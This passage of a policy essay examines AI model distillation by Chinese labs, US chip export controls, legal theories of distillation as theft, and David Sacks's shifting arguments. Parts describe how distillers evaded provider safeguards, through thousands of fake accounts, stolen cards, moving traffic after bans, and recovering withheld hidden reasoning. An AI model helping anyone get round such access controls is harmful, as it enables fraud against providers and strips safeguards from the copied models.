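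Kalanick said that a company that copies its rivals faster and faster eventually has nothing left to copy and has to start inventing. On this view, proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models would be little help in predicting what it could do next. V3 fits this shift from copying to inventing better than R1 does. Amodei, who was no supporter of DeepSeek, called V3 the real innovation and thought R1 essentially replicated o1.

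### The case that chip limits still bind

Amodei drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's success. He argued that greater efficiency does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on training better models. R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and a laboratory with a strong base model could make large gains for perhaps $1 million. Once companies were spending hundreds of millions on reinforcement learning, the number of chips they had would determine who stayed ahead.

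He expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that the controls had to stop China from getting millions of chips, and that they had not been shown to fail just because DeepSeek had a few tens of thousands. He wrote that a buyer can hide $1 billion of purchases but can hardly hide $100 billion.

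DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, agreed that chips were scarce. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. McGuire made the same point about Chinese AI companies generally, citing public statements by the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those leaders have a reason to emphasize the shortage, since it makes their results more impressive and might persuade Washington to ease the ban. But it is hard to explain why they would keep seeking American chips if they could do as well without them.

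The gap in public models has not widened as one would expect from Amodei's argument. That is evidence against his timing but a poor test of the controls, because Chinese companies had other sources of computing power. McGuire noted that DeepSeek could legally have trained its next model entirely on American cloud services. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials feared Chinese companies had acquired a newer generation of banned chips through overseas subsidiaries.

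### Distillation as a substitute for chips

Distillation may be another way around the chip shortage. When a customer in China sends a question to an American model, American chips compute the answer, which also depends on the computation used to train the model. A developer who trains on that answer benefits from both without importing a chip, and the export controls cover only hardware.

The possible saving from distillation was small for R1. DeepSeek spent $10,000 making its fine-tuning samples, while the same amount of text from o1 would have cost roughly $259,000, nearly as much as R1's whole training. Buying o1's answers would have made sense only if it let DeepSeek skip the experiments that taught it how to train a reasoning model, and nobody outside the company knows what those cost. The possible saving grows as training becomes more expensive. If a rival spends $500 million on reinforcement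 learning, a company could get part of the result by buying a few million dollars' worth of the rival model's answers.

Distillation still requires a capable base model, and V3-Base cost about 19 times as much to train as R1's later stages. It also doesn't provide the chips needed to serve millions of users.

Whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models affects what R1 implies about export controls. If R1's reasoning ability came from OpenAI's outputs, R1 would show only that a lab short of chips can follow one that has plenty. R1-Zero's results make that explanation hard to defend for mathematics. Anthropic argued for controls on the grounds that rapid Chinese progress partly reflects American models, and that collecting those models' answers at scale also takes chips. One could equally conclude that chip controls achieve less than their supporters hope unless companies also police their APIs.

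### Sacks's record on chip exports

In office, Sacks pressed for wider sales of American chips. Early on, he opposed the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued a week before its term ended. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could buy. Sacks argued that it kept American technology from spreading and would drive friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. McGuire said in 2026 that the rule was still technically part of the regulations and that the administration had not replaced it.

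Critics warned that chips sold to the Gulf and South-East Asia would end up in China. Sacks replied in June 2025 that the servers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so nobody was going to carry them off in a briefcase, and that an inspector could visit a data centre and count them. That is a good answer to concerns about theft from a known building, but counting the servers would not reveal whether a Chinese company was renting them from abroad.

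According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In between, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its inventory, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that the policy assumed China could not make AI chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks defended the reversal on similar grounds, saying that the H20 was an inferior chip and that refusing to sell it would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market and the revenue to compete abroad. Friedberg had raised the same worry on the podcast.

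In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's training speed. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants who met extra security requirements.

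McGuire called the record "incoherent" and saw no upside in the H200 sales. He argued that American companies were short of chips, so each one that went to China was one they could not use. Sacks estimated the lead at a few months and took that as a reason to win customers quickly, before Huawei could, while McGuire thought a short lead was a reason not to sell a competitor what it most lacked. That December, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. If so, selling American chips would not do much to keep the market from Huawei.

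Huamani and Rugaber reported that by 11 May 2026, two months after Sacks left his post, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. The approved chips have roughly 36 times the training power of DeepSeek's estimated Hopper fleet, and the full request would have given China the millions of chips that Amodei wanted to prevent it from getting.

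A Commerce official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" as of 14 July, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that the department finalised a new export rule on 16 November. That week the administration also moved to block China's remote access to the latest chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it had licences. The sales had been too small to give Chinese laboratories the boost McGuire feared, or to take much of the market from Huawei.

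## Whether distillation is theft, and what Sacks argued in 2026

In January 2025 Sacks said only that it was "possible" that DeepSeek had stolen intellectual property. By July 2026 he was arguing that training on another model's answers is not theft, while senior officials in the administration he advised were threatening to sanction Chinese companies for it. American law has no specific offence of distillation, so a company that objects to it has to prove some other wrong, such as breach of contract, copyright infringement, trade-secret theft or fraudulent access to a computer.

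### What each legal claim requires

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to prove. OpenAI would have to show that a customer accepted its terms, broke them by using the answers to build a competing model, and so caused it a loss. Reaching the company that benefits is harder, because a laboratory that buys stored conversations from a reseller may never have accepted any terms. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, pointed out that much of the conduct happens outside the United States, where American courts can do little about it. Breaking a contract is not normally theft. Sokhansanj (2026) argued in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the concept of theft would have no limit if it covered every breach of a website's terms.

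Copyright is the weakest claim. It protects a human author's expression, and a model is not an author. Sokhansanj noted that distillation does not copy the teacher's software code, which copyright might cover. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, American courts let companies copy a console maker's code because they did so to learn how it functioned. A distiller doesn't copy any code, so it should have an easier defence.

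A trade-secret claim requires that the owner made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret and that someone else acquired it by improper means. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's answers qualify as trade secrets. Sokhansanj thinks they do not, because anyone with an account can get them. But the amount taken may matter. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that anyone could look up online. Sokhansanj regards that case as an outer limit for such claims, since it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

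Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* takes the opposite view. It argues that the right to reverse-engineer belongs to people who own a product outright, and that fake accounts and disguised connections are improper means. Even if the distiller used improper means, the owner still has to show that the information was secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out one theory, that the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together, which its developer offers only through controlled access.

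Sokhansanj made one exception, for distillers who obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July 2026 there was no evidence that any had. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had recovered reasoning that Anthropic withheld from customers. If a court accepted this account, a trade-secret claim over the hidden reasoning would be much stronger than one over ordinary answers.

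The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, covers fraudulent access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information do not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A DeepSeek employee who trained a model on answers from a valid account would therefore probably have broken only a contract. Someone who returns under a false name after a ban, or uses a stolen password, faces more legal risk. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, suggests that this statute may fit better than trade-secret law, but predicts that prosecutors could rarely enforce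 indictments against people in China.

### The charge of hypocrisy

On the January 2025 episode of *All-In*, Jason Calacanis, an investor and the podcast's fourth host, objected that OpenAI had itself trained on other people's work. Others have since made the same complaint about Anthropic. Just Security quoted Elon Musk calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". In *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, Weber and Renbarger (2026) thought both companies deserved the ridicule they got for claiming rights to their models' outputs.

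The charge of hypocrisy is strongest on copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic defend training on published works as lawful learning, so they cannot easily object when a rival learns from their models' output, which has less copyright protection than a novel. But that defence doesn't excuse breaking a contract or using a false identity, and the companies could complain about both without hypocrisy if they had respected other people's terms.

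Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had broken a contract by scraping Reddit posts to train Claude. Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court, according to Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims*. She did not decide whether Anthropic had broken the contract. Her ruling could help Anthropic against distillers, because it treats a contract claim over training data as separate from copyright.

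Just Security answered the charge of inconsistency by arguing that American companies had not used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and that copyright owners can sue them in American courts. It added that the government's interest in national security does not depend on the companies' innocence. That interest gives the government a reason to act, but it does not make the companies' own complaint more consistent.

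### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

The dispute became urgent on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Weber and Renbarger put its price at about a third of its American rivals'. But British and American government testers found it well behind other leading models in cybersecurity.

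On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". Acharya and Chiacu of Reuters reported that he called such covert, large-scale distillation "unacceptable". *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI’s growing ‘industrial distillation’ problem* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using, in Thailand, Nvidia GB300 systems that American rules bar companies from selling to Chinese firms. This export-control allegation could be true even if Moonshot had never distilled anything.

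The timing limits how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable in June, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect its answers, and the American government forced the model off the market during that period. A few weeks might be enough to fine-tune K3 on Fable's answers, but hardly enough to build its base model. In its September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, but said that most of the requests in one large batch went to Opus, a line of models below Fable. It described only one company as targeting Fable, another Chinese developer called Zhipu. The public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is therefore better than the evidence for Kratsios's specific claim about Fable.

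Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. He also raised the possibility of adding companies to the Entity List, which names foreign firms that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the administration was reportedly also considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed an open letter defending open-weight models, and OpenAI later added its name.

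### Sacks's case against a ban

By then Sacks was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He first responded to K3 on 17 July, calling it "concerning" and blaming American policy, including bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. He turned to distillation on the *All-In* episode of 24 July.

Sacks began by arguing that taking a company's weights would be theft, but learning from its model's answers is not. Most of the legal analysis supports him, at least for ordinary answers. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but objected to covert campaigns on an industrial scale. His test was largely how a company got the answers. Sacks's was what the company took, so on that test alone it would make no difference whether a laboratory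 bought its answers openly or used thousands of fake accounts.

Others have tried to separate distillation from the fraud. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, recommends sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. In *The distillation panic*, published on Interconnects, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert supports stopping API abuse but warns that the phrase "distillation attack" will give a common research method a bad name.

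Sacks also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic defend their own training the same way he was defending distillation. This repeats the hypocrisy charge, which is a good answer to a copyright claim but does not address the use of false identities.

Sacks also argued that the companies could stop distillation themselves, since they own the APIs and choose their customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise told Axios that distillation was "definitely a technical issue". But Anthropic described intermediaries who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some resellers also store their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them to laboratories, and Anthropic cannot block a laboratory that never contacts its systems.

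Stricter checks also affect honest customers. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one every 100 seconds per account. A busy programmer's coding agent could send requests at that rate, so a limit low enough to stop Alibaba would also have stopped some paying customers.

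The companies have nevertheless tightened access. Anthropic now asks some suspicious customers to prove their identity, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that American laboratories were clamping down aggressively. It is hard to tell how much this has achieved, because the government restricted chips in the same month. Moonshot's forecast in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) concerns chips rather than distillation. The company expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

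### American developers who use Chinese weights

Sacks was most concerned about what a ban would do to American companies. He said that Thinking Machines, former OpenAI executive Mira Murati's start-up, and the coding company Cursor had both taken Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. They could run the result on their own computers without sending anything to China, so he considered it "not a Chinese model anymore". *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that calling such models tainted would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI.

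Kratsios had answered part of this in an April memo, writing that there was "nothing open" about models that came from malicious exploitation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. That criticizes the Chinese developer but gives no reason to punish Cursor, which had not deceived anyone. A better reply is that if Americans can freely use a model that depends partly on fraud, its developer still gains customers and influence, while the company it copied loses sales. Just Security also warns that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, and running it on an American computer would not restore them.

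The harm to American developers would depend on the form of any penalty. The Entity List formally restricts what suppliers may send to a company, and does not ban anyone from running weights they have already downloaded. Axios nevertheless reported that a listing would in effect cut off access for Americans without a licence. The government could reduce the harm by stating that developers may keep using published weights.

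Sacks accused Anthropic of not wanting competition. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote three days after the episode that he did not support banning open models and considered a ban protectionist and ineffective. He preferred chip controls, safety tests for all models and action against distillation. Sacks's suspicion of the industry had some support, however. Dean Ball, who leads policy work at OpenAI, wrote that he expected the government to avoid a ban and instead create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for anyone using Chinese models. Sacks called using uncertainty as a weapon "completely unacceptable".

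Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and lose business when customers switch to cheaper open ones. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and start-ups save on one of their largest costs by using open models. More than 200 start-ups and investors formed a trade association that summer and made opposing a ban its first campaign. As an AI investor, Sacks is among those who can profit from cheap models.

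### Whether anyone had proved the accusation

Sacks's last objection was that no evidentiary process had shown the Chinese models to be tainted. This fairly described the public record on K3 when he spoke. Kratsios had cited "information" without publishing it, and Brockman had said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had distilled OpenAI's.

China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar objection. A spokesperson said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal basis, and were a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The spokesperson did not name any such company or address the fake accounts.

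On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the brand Zhipu uses abroad. The agencies found that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this. CISA also urged AI companies to protect their own platforms, according to AFCEA, advice similar to what Sacks had recommended.

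Anthropic published its own figures the same month. The daily averages here assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
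| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The new DeepSeek figure weakens an argument Sokhansanj made in July. Anthropic's February report had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and Sokhansanj suggested that this might be ordinary industry practice. The new figure is about 80 times as large. The count for Alibaba had also grown. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported that in June Anthropic had accused the company of 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks.

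This is much more specific than anything the public had in July, but it is still not the process Sacks asked for, because the accused companies had no hearing and Anthropic has not released the account records. Export law requires less than that. Just Security notes that the government can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests.

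The Commerce Department cited the risk of chip diversion when it listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba in November, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), so the listing was not a penalty for distillation.

### How his position changed

On the July 2026 episode, Sacks cited his January 2025 interview as proof that he had raised distillation first. He made the accusation publicly a day before OpenAI named DeepSeek, although Microsoft had reportedly alerted OpenAI to suspicious traffic months earlier. He remembered speaking to Laura Ingraham, but Fox News reported that he made the remarks on a different programme, *The Story*. He may have given both interviews, but the published quotations do not establish that.

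Sacks's view of what companies should do about distillation has hardly changed. In 2025 he predicted that they would take steps to prevent it, and in 2026 he said they could stop it themselves. He still accepts that they may enforce their terms of service.

Sacks now gives much less weight to the harm from distillation. In 2025 he spoke of "copycat models", but in 2026 he treated learning from a model's outputs as legitimate and worried more about American developers losing access to Chinese model weights. One reason may be that some American products were by then built on Chinese open models.

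Sacks also asked for more evidence in 2026 than he had offered in 2025, when he said on television that there was "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek but didn't say what it was. By 2026 several American companies had publicly made detailed accusations, and he objected that no formal process had established them. A higher standard is reasonable when the government is considering a ban, which nobody was discussing in the 2025 interview. But Sacks applied it both to punishing people for using the models and to calling the models tainted, and his own claim about DeepSeek would not have met it.
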